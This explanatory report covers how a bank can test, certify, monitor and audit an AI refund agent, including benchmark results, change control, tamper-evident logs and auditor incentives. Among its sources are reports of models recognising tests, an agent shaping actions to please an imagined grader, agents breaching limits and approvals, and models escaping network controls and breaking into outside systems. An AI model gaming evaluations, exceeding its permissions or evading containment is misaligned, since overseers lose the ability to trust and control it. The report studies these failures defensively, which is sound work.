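*FraudBench* comes closer to the refund agent's job, because its simulated callers lie about who they are, change tactics and file false disputes. Each of the four agents tested had 17 tools and could freeze cards, move money and file disputes. They handled between 49% and 65% of 107 tasks securely. Pai and Xian, whose company is in the agent business, call these results preliminary, and they ran each task only once. With 107 tasks, chance alone could move each score by about nine percentage points either way, so the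 agents' ranking matters less than how often they all failed.

These rates are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses. They don't predict what share of the bank's disputes will go wrong, because the researchers chose hard cases and most of the bank's customers are honest.

### Mistakes that nobody provoked

Rupawalla's results suggest that the double refund is a realistic worry. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge the processing fees. The models had the right information and nobody was attacking them, but all four sometimes subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of them the customer ended up $344.20 short.

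Overall, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed between 34% and 55% of their attempts at the tasks. Outdated technology doesn't explain these results, since the models were not old. The benchmark has weaknesses. Rupawalla built the tasks with help from some of the models he tested, used one of them as the simulated colleague, and keeps the test environments private. Many tasks were also more complicated than a card dispute. Still, a biased grader can hardly explain the double charge, which is a matter of arithmetic.

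### Agents that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

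Asking models whether a prompt is a test measures whether they can tell. It doesn't show whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They do seem to register the difference without being asked, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models it covered.

Evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models that say they are in a test behave much the same anyway. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so such a change is possible in principle. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared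 to recognise the evaluation.

While Rupawalla was developing his banking tasks, one agent split a $204 credit in two because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The customer got the right amount, but the agent had chosen its action to satisfy an imagined grader. Another agent described an email as "likely planted".

The refund agent's ability to recognise a test probably matters less for honest mistakes than for deliberate rule-breaking. The agent doesn't choose to forget an earlier refund, so recognising the test may not help it much. The bank can reduce the problem by using realistic names, amounts and histories, and by comparing the agent's error rate in testing with its rate in a sample of live disputes. If the live rate is much higher, either the agent recognised the test or the test cases were too easy, and the bank has reason to distrust the test.

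### A limit outside the model

The payment system can limit the damage from failures that testing misses. Suppose its code allows one refund per disputed charge, of at most $500. If 120 of the month's disputes end in wrong refunds, the bank loses at most

120 × $500 = $60,000

A $500 limit on the loss from each failure holds whatever the agent intends. If five failures in testing imply an upper bound of 420 failures a month, the maximum monthly loss would be $210,000. The number of failures is still a statistical estimate that depends on the quality of the test, while the $500 depends only on whether the limit works.

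A tester can check the refund limit much more thoroughly than they can check the agent, because ordinary payment software should treat the same request the same way every time. A few dozen cases may be enough, including refunds of $500 and $500.01, a second refund on the same charge, and two requests sent at the same moment. The tester should also look for other ways to move money, since a limit on refunds is of little use if the agent can issue a $2,000 "goodwill credit" through another tool.

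Ling and colleagues found an example of why such limits shouldn't depend on the agent. They had eight models manage investments under a rule that capped how much each could put into a risky asset. None of the models broke the cap when a user openly asked them to, but when they just had a target for returns, two broke it in 92% and 94% of the cases in which they acted, and two others did so in more than 30%.

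A tester who only asked the agent to break the rule would therefore have given all eight models a perfect score. The bank could create the same pressure by telling its agent to settle 95% of disputes at first contact. The agent might then approve doubtful claims to reach the target, even with no fraudster involved.

Approvals need the same protection. In nine of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to wait for permission before moving money. It made a payment without the right approval in 41 of the 255 attempts in which it acted. In one of those 41, it transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, even though it had seen that a larger request was still pending. A payment system that compared each payment with the approval record could have refused all 41.

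A limit on each refund still leaves room for large losses. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) lists duplicate billing and splitting payments to avoid limits among established card frauds that automated parties can now attempt at machine speed. Allowing only one refund per charge stops some of this, but a fraudster could still dispute 50 separate charges of $500 and collect $25,000. The bank could add per-customer and daily limits. If it normally refunds $1 million a day and pauses the agent at $1.5 million, an agent that approved every request could pay out at most $1.5 million that day before staff looked at it.

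None of these limits stops the agent from telling an impostor a customer's address or recent purchases. A bank can't rule this out by choosing the model with the best overall score. Of the eight models in Ling and colleagues' test, GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate of violations, at 8.5%, but the highest rate of privacy violations, at 41.7%.

A refund limit also doesn't protect a customer whose valid $400 claim the agent rejects, or one to whom it gives false information about her rights. If the agent can change contact details, a fraudster might use it to redirect a customer's mail and steal from her later through another channel. The bank can prevent some of these harms by giving the agent less access. For example, the agent can't change an address if it has no tool for doing so, or reveal a full card number it never receives.

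## What happens to a certificate when the agent changes

A test result describes the version of the agent that was tested. The vendor and the bank keep changing the agent, and nobody can reliably predict how a change to an AI model or its instructions will affect its behaviour. Suppose customers find the refund agent curt, so the vendor adds a sentence telling it to apologise and settle matters quickly. The refund policy hasn't changed, but the agent may now pay claims it would have questioned before. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. A language model processes all its instructions together, so one new sentence can affect any decision.

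A new version can also score the same as the old one and still cost the bank more. If the old version got 7 of 500 test disputes wrong by rejecting valid $20 claims, and the new one gets 7 wrong by paying forged $480 claims, both are right 98.6% of the time.

The Financial Stability Board warns in its final guidance that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if the agents gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS. AIUC had asked the Board to define which changes should lead to new tests.

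### What counts as a material change

AIUC proposes defining a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a control, the agent's operating envelope, or an earlier conclusion about its safety. The operating envelope is the tools, permissions, limits and uses the bank has approved for the agent. A change only has to be capable of these effects, so the vendor can't wait to see whether refunds go wrong before calling it material.

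AIUC lists ten groups of such changes. A new model version puts nearly every behavioural result in doubt, since every decision depends on the model. So do a new model supplier, further training and different safety settings. A change to the prompt (the agent's standing instructions) can affect just as many results, as the sentence about apologising shows.

New tools and permissions are easier to reason about. If the vendor adds a tool for emailing merchants, the agent can send a customer's details outside the bank for the first time, a risk no earlier test could have covered. If the bank lets the agent read savings accounts as well as card accounts, the agent may be no more likely to open the wrong account, but it can reveal more when it does.

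Memory can help an agent avoid some mistakes but also expose it to new kinds of fraud. An agent that remembers earlier conversations might avoid paying the honest customer her $300 twice. But a fraudster could write in one conversation that the bank has already verified him, then file a false claim three weeks later. A test made up of single conversations would miss this weakness.

A new data source, such as letters from a different group of merchants, gives outsiders another place to hide instructions. The bank's customers can change without any change to the software, for example if it takes over a smaller bank whose customers mostly write in Spanish. AIUC also includes events outside the agent, such as a new threat or a near miss, where something stopped an event before it caused harm.

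A vendor that releases software every week would make material changes almost constantly. AIUC therefore prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, provided someone can show which parts the change does not affect. This is usually possible when the payment code changes, but much harder when the model does.

### The refund agent from January to April

Suppose the bank persuades the vendor to have AIUC test a copy of the bank's own installation before certifying the agent in January. The agent mishandles 5 of 5,000 different disputes, a rate that would mean about 200 a month at the bank's volume. AIUC also tries a set of attacks, and the bank confirms that its payment system refuses any refund above $500 and any second refund on the same charge. In March the vendor switches to a newer model, and in April the bank raises the agent's refund limit to $2,000.

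| Evidence from January | After the new model in March | After the new limit in April |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's rules on staff access | Still holds | Still holds |
| Payment system enforces the refund limit | Still holds | Repeat with refunds of $2,000 and $2,000.01 |
| Payment system allows one refund per charge | Still holds | Probably holds, but repeat it, since it takes minutes |
| 5 errors in 5,000 disputes | Repeat in full | Add disputes between $500 and $2,000 |
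| Resistance to forged notes and other attacks | Repeat, with some new attacks | Repeat with larger claims |
| Staff approve refunds above $500 | Check that the agent still prepares these cases properly | No longer applies between $500 and $2,000 |

In March, AIUC can run the January disputes through the new model, as long as the vendor hasn't adjusted the agent to pass them. Suppose the new model mishandles 14. Two of these also defeated the old model, and 12 are new errors. It also gets right three disputes that the old model got wrong. The comparison depends on the 15 disputes where the models differ. If the two were equally reliable, each of the 15 would be as likely to go against one as the other, and the chance of at least 12 going against the new model would be

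(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 ≈ 1.8%

So the new model is probably worse at this job, even if its supplier sells it as an upgrade. Its 14 errors correspond to about 560 a month. At 20 cents per simulated dispute, the test would have cost the bank $1,000. The bank could then ask the vendor to go back to the January model until the vendor has fixed the problem, provided the supplier still offers that model.

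The April change increases the possible loss from each error. Even if the vendor gets the agent back to 200 errors a month, those errors could cost up to $400,000 instead of $100,000. The error rate may also rise, because a $1,700 dispute is more likely to involve a cancelled holiday or a half-finished kitchen than a duplicate charge for lunch, and in January the agent never had to decide such a case alone. A successful forged note is also worth up to four times as much, so it will attract more persistent fraudsters.

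The two changes call for different responses under AIUC's proposal. The new model leaves the agent within its operating envelope, so a targeted retest may be enough. The higher limit takes the agent outside the envelope, so the bank should reconsider its approval before raising the limit. For example, the bank could raise the limit to $1,000 first and have staff check a sample of the larger refunds for a month.

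### Who knows that something changed

AIUC-1 requires a vendor that switches to a new model to record who approved the switch and to test the new version internally before release, but neither requirement obliges the vendor to tell the bank. The bank will find out promptly only if its contract requires notice. If the model's supplier alters the model without changing its name, even the vendor may not know.

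The bank knows about the new limit, but if the limit is set in its own payment system, the vendor and AIUC may never learn that it changed. By May, the vendor and the bank could be looking at the same valid certificate while the vendor believes the agent can pay out only $500 at a time and the bank believes the agent is still running the January model.

Certifiers' reporting rules only partly solve this. Amtivo, which certifies management systems, tells clients to report changes such as new owners, extra sites, different staffing levels and changes to the management system. A vendor could replace its AI model without changing any of these. HITRUST's *Significant Changes* is stricter because it limits a certification to the systems in scope and requires the holder to notify HITRUST of a significant change that may affect it. But the holder must first recognise that the change is significant,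 and the notice goes to HITRUST, so a bank still needs a notice clause in its contract with the vendor. A sensible clause would require, for example, 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt or tools, and would commit the bank to telling the vendor about new limits and uses.

### Certified scope and actual use

An agent can also end up working outside its approved scope because people give it new tasks. A Financial Stability Board draft described an institution that "certifies" its own agents, records each one's permitted scope in an inventory, and reuses agents for other purposes. In its response, EthicAI warned that the certification becomes "a potentially stale label" unless someone compares that scope with actual use over time.

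An outside certificate is probably even more likely to become outdated than the internal certification EthicAI wrote about, because the certifier rarely sees what the bank does with the agent afterwards. Suppose the refund agent works well, so the mortgage department starts sending it complaints about fees. The agent has the same name, model and certificate, but nobody has tested it on mortgage fee complaints, and the bank's refund policy for card disputes may be wrong for them.

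The bank could detect work outside the agent's certified scope by counting its cases by type. If the agent handled 200,000 card disputes in January, then 188,000 card disputes and 12,000 mortgage complaints in September, 6% of its September work was outside that scope. The bank could also prevent this by giving the agent credentials that work only for card disputes. The mortgage department would then have to request access, and someone would have to decide whether to test the agent first.

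AIUC suggests keeping a record of the tested configuration, the date and scope of the tests, unresolved findings, the accountable owner and the events that should trigger a new assessment. The record would also give the agent a status, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. A status is more useful than an expiry date because the refund agent's status could change on the day the vendor changed its model.

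### What each kind of review would miss

| Review | What it would find in the example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Next January, the vendor's record of the March model change | How the change affected refunds, unless someone also tests the agent |
| Quarterly retest | In April, the new model's higher error rate | The $2,000 limit, if AIUC's copy still has the old one |
| Retest triggered by change | The higher error rate before the new model goes live, and problems with larger claims before the limit rises | Changes that nobody reports or considers material, and new kinds of fraud |
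| Continuous monitoring | What the live agent does under its real limit | Failures that haven't happened yet, and wrong refunds that look like correct ones |

The delay matters because the new model makes about 360 more errors a month than the old one. A quarterly retest in early April would find the problem after roughly a month. If the bank relied on the annual audit, the new model would have made about 3,600 extra errors by the following January, and the auditor might find only that the right person had approved it.

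Under the *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) of UL, an American testing company, a certificate is valid for three years, with ongoing surveillance to confirm that the customer has adequate processes. A vendor that switches models every six months would be on its sixth before the certificate expired. Good processes make each switch less dangerous, but the original test results still wouldn't apply to the sixth model.

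Retesting after a change is probably the most valuable of the four for the refund agent, because it can stop a bad version before it pays anyone. Its main weakness is that it can miss small declines that add up. If the vendor edits the prompt 12 times in a year and each edit lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, no single edit looks serious, but accuracy falls from 98.6% to 96.2% and wrong decisions rise from 2,800 a month to 7,600. The vendor can avoid this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one AIUC certified.

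### Records that the agent can't alter

Monitoring starts with a reliable record of what the agent did. For each refund, the log should show what the customer wrote, which documents the agent read, which tools it called and with what amounts, whose permissions it used, whether a person approved the payment, and what the payment system then did. The payment system and other ordinary software should write these entries, because an agent that can edit its own log could erase a mistake.

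The bank can also make tampering with the logs detectable. One method is to give each log entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate every later code as well. If the bank stores the latest code somewhere else, it won't match the recalculated one. Under AIUC-1, vendors "may" have tamper-evident logs but don't have to, so a bank can't assume that a certified agent comes with them.

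Many AI models produce a written account of their reasoning, and the Financial Stability Board recommended in its draft that this account be recorded in some cases. AIUC objects that the account may not match the steps the model took, so an auditor who relies on it may gain false confidence. The Board acknowledges this possible mismatch in its annex. Storing the account can also expose private customer data or trade secrets. AIUC would allow summaries of the reasoning as a supplement, but only as "unverified explanations".

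In the case of the forged note, the agent might give a reason that sounds fine, such as that the fraud team had approved the claim. But the log would show that this "approval" came from a file the customer had uploaded and that the fraud team's system had no matching entry. An investigator could establish what went wrong without trusting anything the agent wrote about itself.

Stated reasoning is still worth reading. One agent's reasoning revealed that it had split a $204 credit to satisfy an imagined grader, whereas the payments alone would only have looked odd. AIUC's standard seems to reflect this, since one of its optional controls includes logging reasoning "where available". It makes sense to use the reasoning to decide where to look, then check the log to establish what happened.

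### Alerts, shutdown and drills

Alerts based on totals catch large problems quickly. The bank handles about 6,700 disputes a day. If the agent normally approves 70% of them, chance alone gives the daily approval rate a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 6,700) ≈ 0.56 percentage points

A jump to 75% would therefore stand out on the first day. But the March model makes only 360 extra errors a month, or 12 a day. Even if all of them were wrong approvals, they would raise the approval rate by just 0.18 percentage points, well within its normal variation. Staff who checked 1,000 random decisions a month would expect to find about three errors instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Running the same disputes through both models detects this change far better than watching live totals.

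Alerts for events that should never happen are more sensitive. The payment system will block a second refund on the same charge, so neither the bank nor its customers lose money when the agent attempts one. But if the agent made two attempts a week with the old model and makes 40 with the new one, the bank knows something is wrong. This only works if the bank logs blocked attempts as well as completed payments.

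Someone then has to be able to act on the alert. EthicAI recommends naming a responsible person for each class of action an agent can take, so that the bank can identify that person within minutes. For refunds, that person might first cut the limit to $50, then require approval for every payment, and disconnect the agent only if those steps fail. AIUC's proposal would also have the institution test whether such interventions work. The test should include refunds already under way, because the agent may have sent the payment system a queue of requests just before staff disconnected it.

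Turning the agent off also helps less if nobody can do its work. A clerk who settles 40 disputes a day settles about 840 in a month of 21 working days, so the bank would need around 240 clerks to replace the agent. If it has kept 60, they can handle only a quarter of the disputes. EthicAI proposes regular "AI-off" drills for critical work, in which staff work without the system. A drill would show how fast the backlog grows and whether clerks who have spent a year approving the agent's suggestions can still judge a dispute themselves.

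### What US banks tightened after July 2026

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

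Reuters' sources knew of no bank affected by such incidents, but several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The changes that followed mainly concern agents that banks developed themselves, though most would suit a purchased refund agent just as well:

- Banks restricted which systems and credentials agents can use, and separated agents more firmly from critical systems.
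- They kept test environments apart from the systems they use for daily business.
- They limited how long agents can work and how much they can do.
- They moved passwords, activity records and important security controls further out of agents' reach, partly so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did.
- They reviewed "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it started.
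- They tested backup arrangements for work such as loan processing and fraud detection.

Banks were also studying how to notice when an agent uses a human employee's credentials. This is hard to detect from any log, because the agent's actions would appear under the employee's name.

The evidence is fairly thin. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some of the measures, such as the limits on working time, came from only one of them. No named bank described its controls, so the report doesn't establish how common they are or how well they work. Reuters' *Insider*, a German-language report, adds that many banks already had such restrictions before the incident and then tightened them.

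Still, the measures are sensible, because most of them work even if the agent misbehaves in a way no tester foresaw. One source told Reuters that the July episode showed written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for the OCC, said agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing didn't reveal, and that banks now put much more emphasis on monitoring them.

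New controls can introduce faults, which is presumably why AIUC counts changes to monitoring and oversight as potentially material. Suppose the bank limits the refund agent to ten minutes per dispute, and the time runs out after the agent has paid a customer $300 but before it has closed the case. When the agent resumes the case, it may pay her again. The bank should test the time limit with a few interrupted disputes before using it on real customers, and keep the payment system's rule of one refund per charge.

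## Who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see

The refund agent's vendor chooses and pays both the accountant who signs its SOC 2 report and the body that certifies its management system. Vendors that commission their own model validations, as Bretton probably did, choose and pay those assessors too. The vendor also largely decides which logs, documents and staff the assessors can see. A bank that relies on a favourable finding therefore needs to know what the assessor stood to lose by reporting an unfavourable one, and whether the assessor had enough access to find a problem.

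### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an assessor makes $30,000 a year in profit from the vendor and expects to keep it as a client for five years. The assessor discovers that the agent pays too many forged claims. If it reports this, the vendor may hire somebody more lenient, and the assessor loses $150,000. If it softens the finding, it keeps the money unless someone finds out, which would cost it, say, $2 million in penalties and lost clients. A purely selfish assessor would soften the finding if

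q × $2,000,000 < $150,000

where *q* is the probability of discovery. This is the case whenever *q* is below 7.5%, and few people ever recheck an auditor's work. Nobody has to take a bribe. The assessor can test a smaller sample, accept a weak explanation or call a serious failure minor.

Most auditors are not purely selfish, and a reputation for strictness can be worth money. But the vendor hires the auditor, and the bank is the one that values strictness. A bank that sees only a favourable opinion also can't tell whether the auditor was strict or lenient.

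### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, though the researchers estimated that a proper audit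 of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
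- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

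Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

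The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Their skills and equipment were presumably the same in both places, so the difference probably came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

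About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because honest reports put them at much greater risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

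The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11. The reduction was clear only for water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, gives a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence for air. J-PAL also reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the whole state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice over the assignments.

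### Would the same reforms work for AI audits?

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has this conflict of interest, or at least gives auditors little reason to tell the truth. But they warn that their findings about the remedy may not apply to other industries or countries. They tested its four parts as a package, so they have only hints of how much each contributed. For example, reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, as it would if auditors had become more honest.

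Rechecks would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose an assessor reports five errors in 5,000 test disputes, a rate of 0.1%. A second assessor runs 1,000 new disputes of the same kind and finds six errors instead of the expected one. If the true rate were 0.1%, six or more errors would turn up only about 0.06% of the time, so the bank would have good reason to question the first result. If rechecks always exposed softened findings, a 20% chance of a recheck would also deter the selfish assessor, who would lose $400,000 on average by softening a finding to protect $150,000 in profit.

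Paying AI assessors for agreement with a recheck might punish good judgement, because two senior clerks can honestly disagree about whether a customer deserved a refund, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Such payments would work better for failures that software can count, such as a second refund on the same charge.

Random assignment is harder when certification is voluntary. Gujarat's plants needed an audit by law, but an AI vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can get a different certificate. Banks could solve this if enough of them acted together. For example, twenty banks that use the same vendor could draw an auditor's name from an approved list, charge the vendor a fixed fee and accept no other report. Auditors also need more time to learn an AI vendor's systems than to inspect a factory chimney, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments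 of more than a year for complicated clients.

Even an honest audit would give the vendor little reason to fix anything if the bank kept the refund limit at $500 whatever the auditor found. The contract could instead return the limit to $50 if a recheck finds an error rate above 0.2%.

Another approach is to give the assessor a stake in being right, as AIUC says its insurance business does. Reputation can also help. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupt market. But they don't expect reputation to be enough, and they point to credit ratings. Strobl and Xia, whom they cite, compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

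### The allegations against Delve

A similar dispute over SOC 2 reports arose in March 2026. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the compliance startup Delve of faking evidence for its customers and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved reports without proper checks. The writer claimed to work for a former Delve customer. According to American Bazaar, Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims".

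Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes an allegation that Delve generated identical audit reports, and Delve's reply that the similarities come from standard industry templates. Some customers have announced that they are moving to competitors, but a customer might do this just to avoid awkward questions from its own clients. The press coverage doesn't establish who is right.

Delve's explanation plausibly accounts for at least some of the similarity, since companies that use the same compliance software may well describe their controls in the same words. But a template would not normally produce the same test results. A bank with hundreds of vendors can therefore check an auditor by comparing test results across its reports. If three unrelated vendors' reports from one auditor all list 14 departing employees, a sample of five and no exceptions, the bank should call the auditor to discuss the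 samples.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says such practices are probably not the norm but advises buyers to ask who performed the audit and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. Buyers also have reason to ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor, because an auditor that gets 200 clients a year through one compliance company has much more to lose by annoying that company than by annoying any single client.

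### What each kind of access can support

An honest auditor can still miss a problem that the vendor doesn't let it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that outsiders can't properly verify an AI developer's safety claims from public information and public products. It distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from gray-box access to some of the system's workings and white-box access to all of them. The same distinctions are useful for auditing the refund agent.

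| The assessor can see | A claim this can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's replies | It refused these 400 forged notes | Whether it read a stranger's account along the way |
| Logs of tool calls and payments | In these disputes, it opened only the right accounts | Whether the logs are complete |
| Instructions, configuration and code | The $500 limit is in the payment software, not just in the agent's instructions | How the agent handles ambiguous claims |
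| The model's internals | Tests found no sign that it was deliberately doing badly or hiding an ability | Whether the methods would have found one |
| Staff and internal documents | The vendor followed its release procedure and investigated known failures | How often the agent fails |

These kinds of access support different claims, so more of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An assessor with full access to the model's internals but no logs from the bank couldn't establish whether the agent paid anyone twice last month. For most of the bank's questions, logs and configuration are probably more useful than internals, which a vendor that buys its model usually can't provide.

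Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to switch safeguards off. Suppose the refund agent pays 2 of 400 forged notes with its message filter on and 120 of 400 with it off. The first result is reassuring, but the second shows how much the agent relies on the filter, so the bank knows to treat any change to it as urgent.

Deep access creates risks for the vendor, whose auditor may also work for its competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that other industries already use, such as monitored laptops, work on the vendor's premises, and separate teams that each see only part of the material. A secure test environment can protect the auditor too, by preventing the vendor from watching the tests and adjusting its product to pass them. One such environment has been tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside production.

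If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do. For example, if the vendor can't produce the refund logs for three days in July, the auditor should disclose the gap and treat as unproven the claim that every refund was logged, rather than just sampling the other 28 days and reporting no exceptions.

### Four levels of assurance

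Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
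| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

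At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks statistically that the model it tested is the one customers are using. This check could reveal a model change that the company hadn't announced.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the best that current practice had achieved and said the top two levels were not yet feasible. Payment rules become stricter at higher levels. AAL-2 auditors shouldn't depend too heavily on one client's fees, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay, much as in Gujarat.

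AIUC-1's four to eight weeks of tests and control checks look most like AAL-1 in length and access. But the comparison is loose, because Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop frontier models. They explicitly exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems, so the levels would not cover the bank. The refund agent's vendor is a borderline case, because Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for example by adding tools.

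The paper argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is "fully credible" only if the underlying model has been audited too. This is too strong for some of the refund agent's controls, because a tester can confirm that the payment system refuses a $501 refund without knowing anything about the model. The argument is much more persuasive for rare or hidden behaviour, such as a model acting differently when it detects a test, because the bank and the vendor have little chance of finding such behaviour themselves.

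Several authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two work for AIUC, so many of them stand to benefit if companies buy more audits. They acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and to prevent this they want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

### An assessment that includes the bank's own staff

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to the bank's situation because its approach covers the people who use an AI system as well as those who build it. It starts from five requirements: an assessment should examine both how people built a system and what it does, cover the system's whole life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend concrete improvements, and have evidence that the assessment itself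 works.

The assessor begins with a table that shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. Next, the assessor interviews groups including managers, developers, users and people the system affects, with separate questions for each group. The assessor then compares the answers, data and test results with a rubric of good practice and writes a report with recommendations.

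For the refund agent, the interviews would include the clerks who approve refunds above $500. A clerk might admit that she approves 300 requests a day and reads about 20 of them, which the approval records wouldn't show. Some customers might also say in interviews that they gave up on valid claims because the agent kept asking for the same receipt. The logs may list those claims only as closed.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems: a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and effective at finding problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

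This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers ran both trials of their method themselves, and neither system was an agent that moves money. The six experts gave opinions on the method but didn't apply it. A stronger test would have two independent teams assess the same system, one with the method and one without, and compare how many real faults each found. The researchers call for larger and longer studies, and they don't claim to have shown that a good process causes good results.

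Some people prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they want the assessor to help improve the system instead of just judging it afterwards. Staff may also be more open with someone who is there to help. But an assessor that recommends a new approval screen in March and returns in September to assess it is partly judging its own advice, so the bank should have a different firm do the September assessment.

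### What a bank can learn about the underlying model

Laws on AI developers give the bank some information about the model its agent runs on, but mostly about dangers much larger than errors such as a wrong refund. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to issue a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of these risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

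SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply without testing whether its model pays forged $480 claims. The report must also list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, so the bank can at least check whether they rule out handling disputes.

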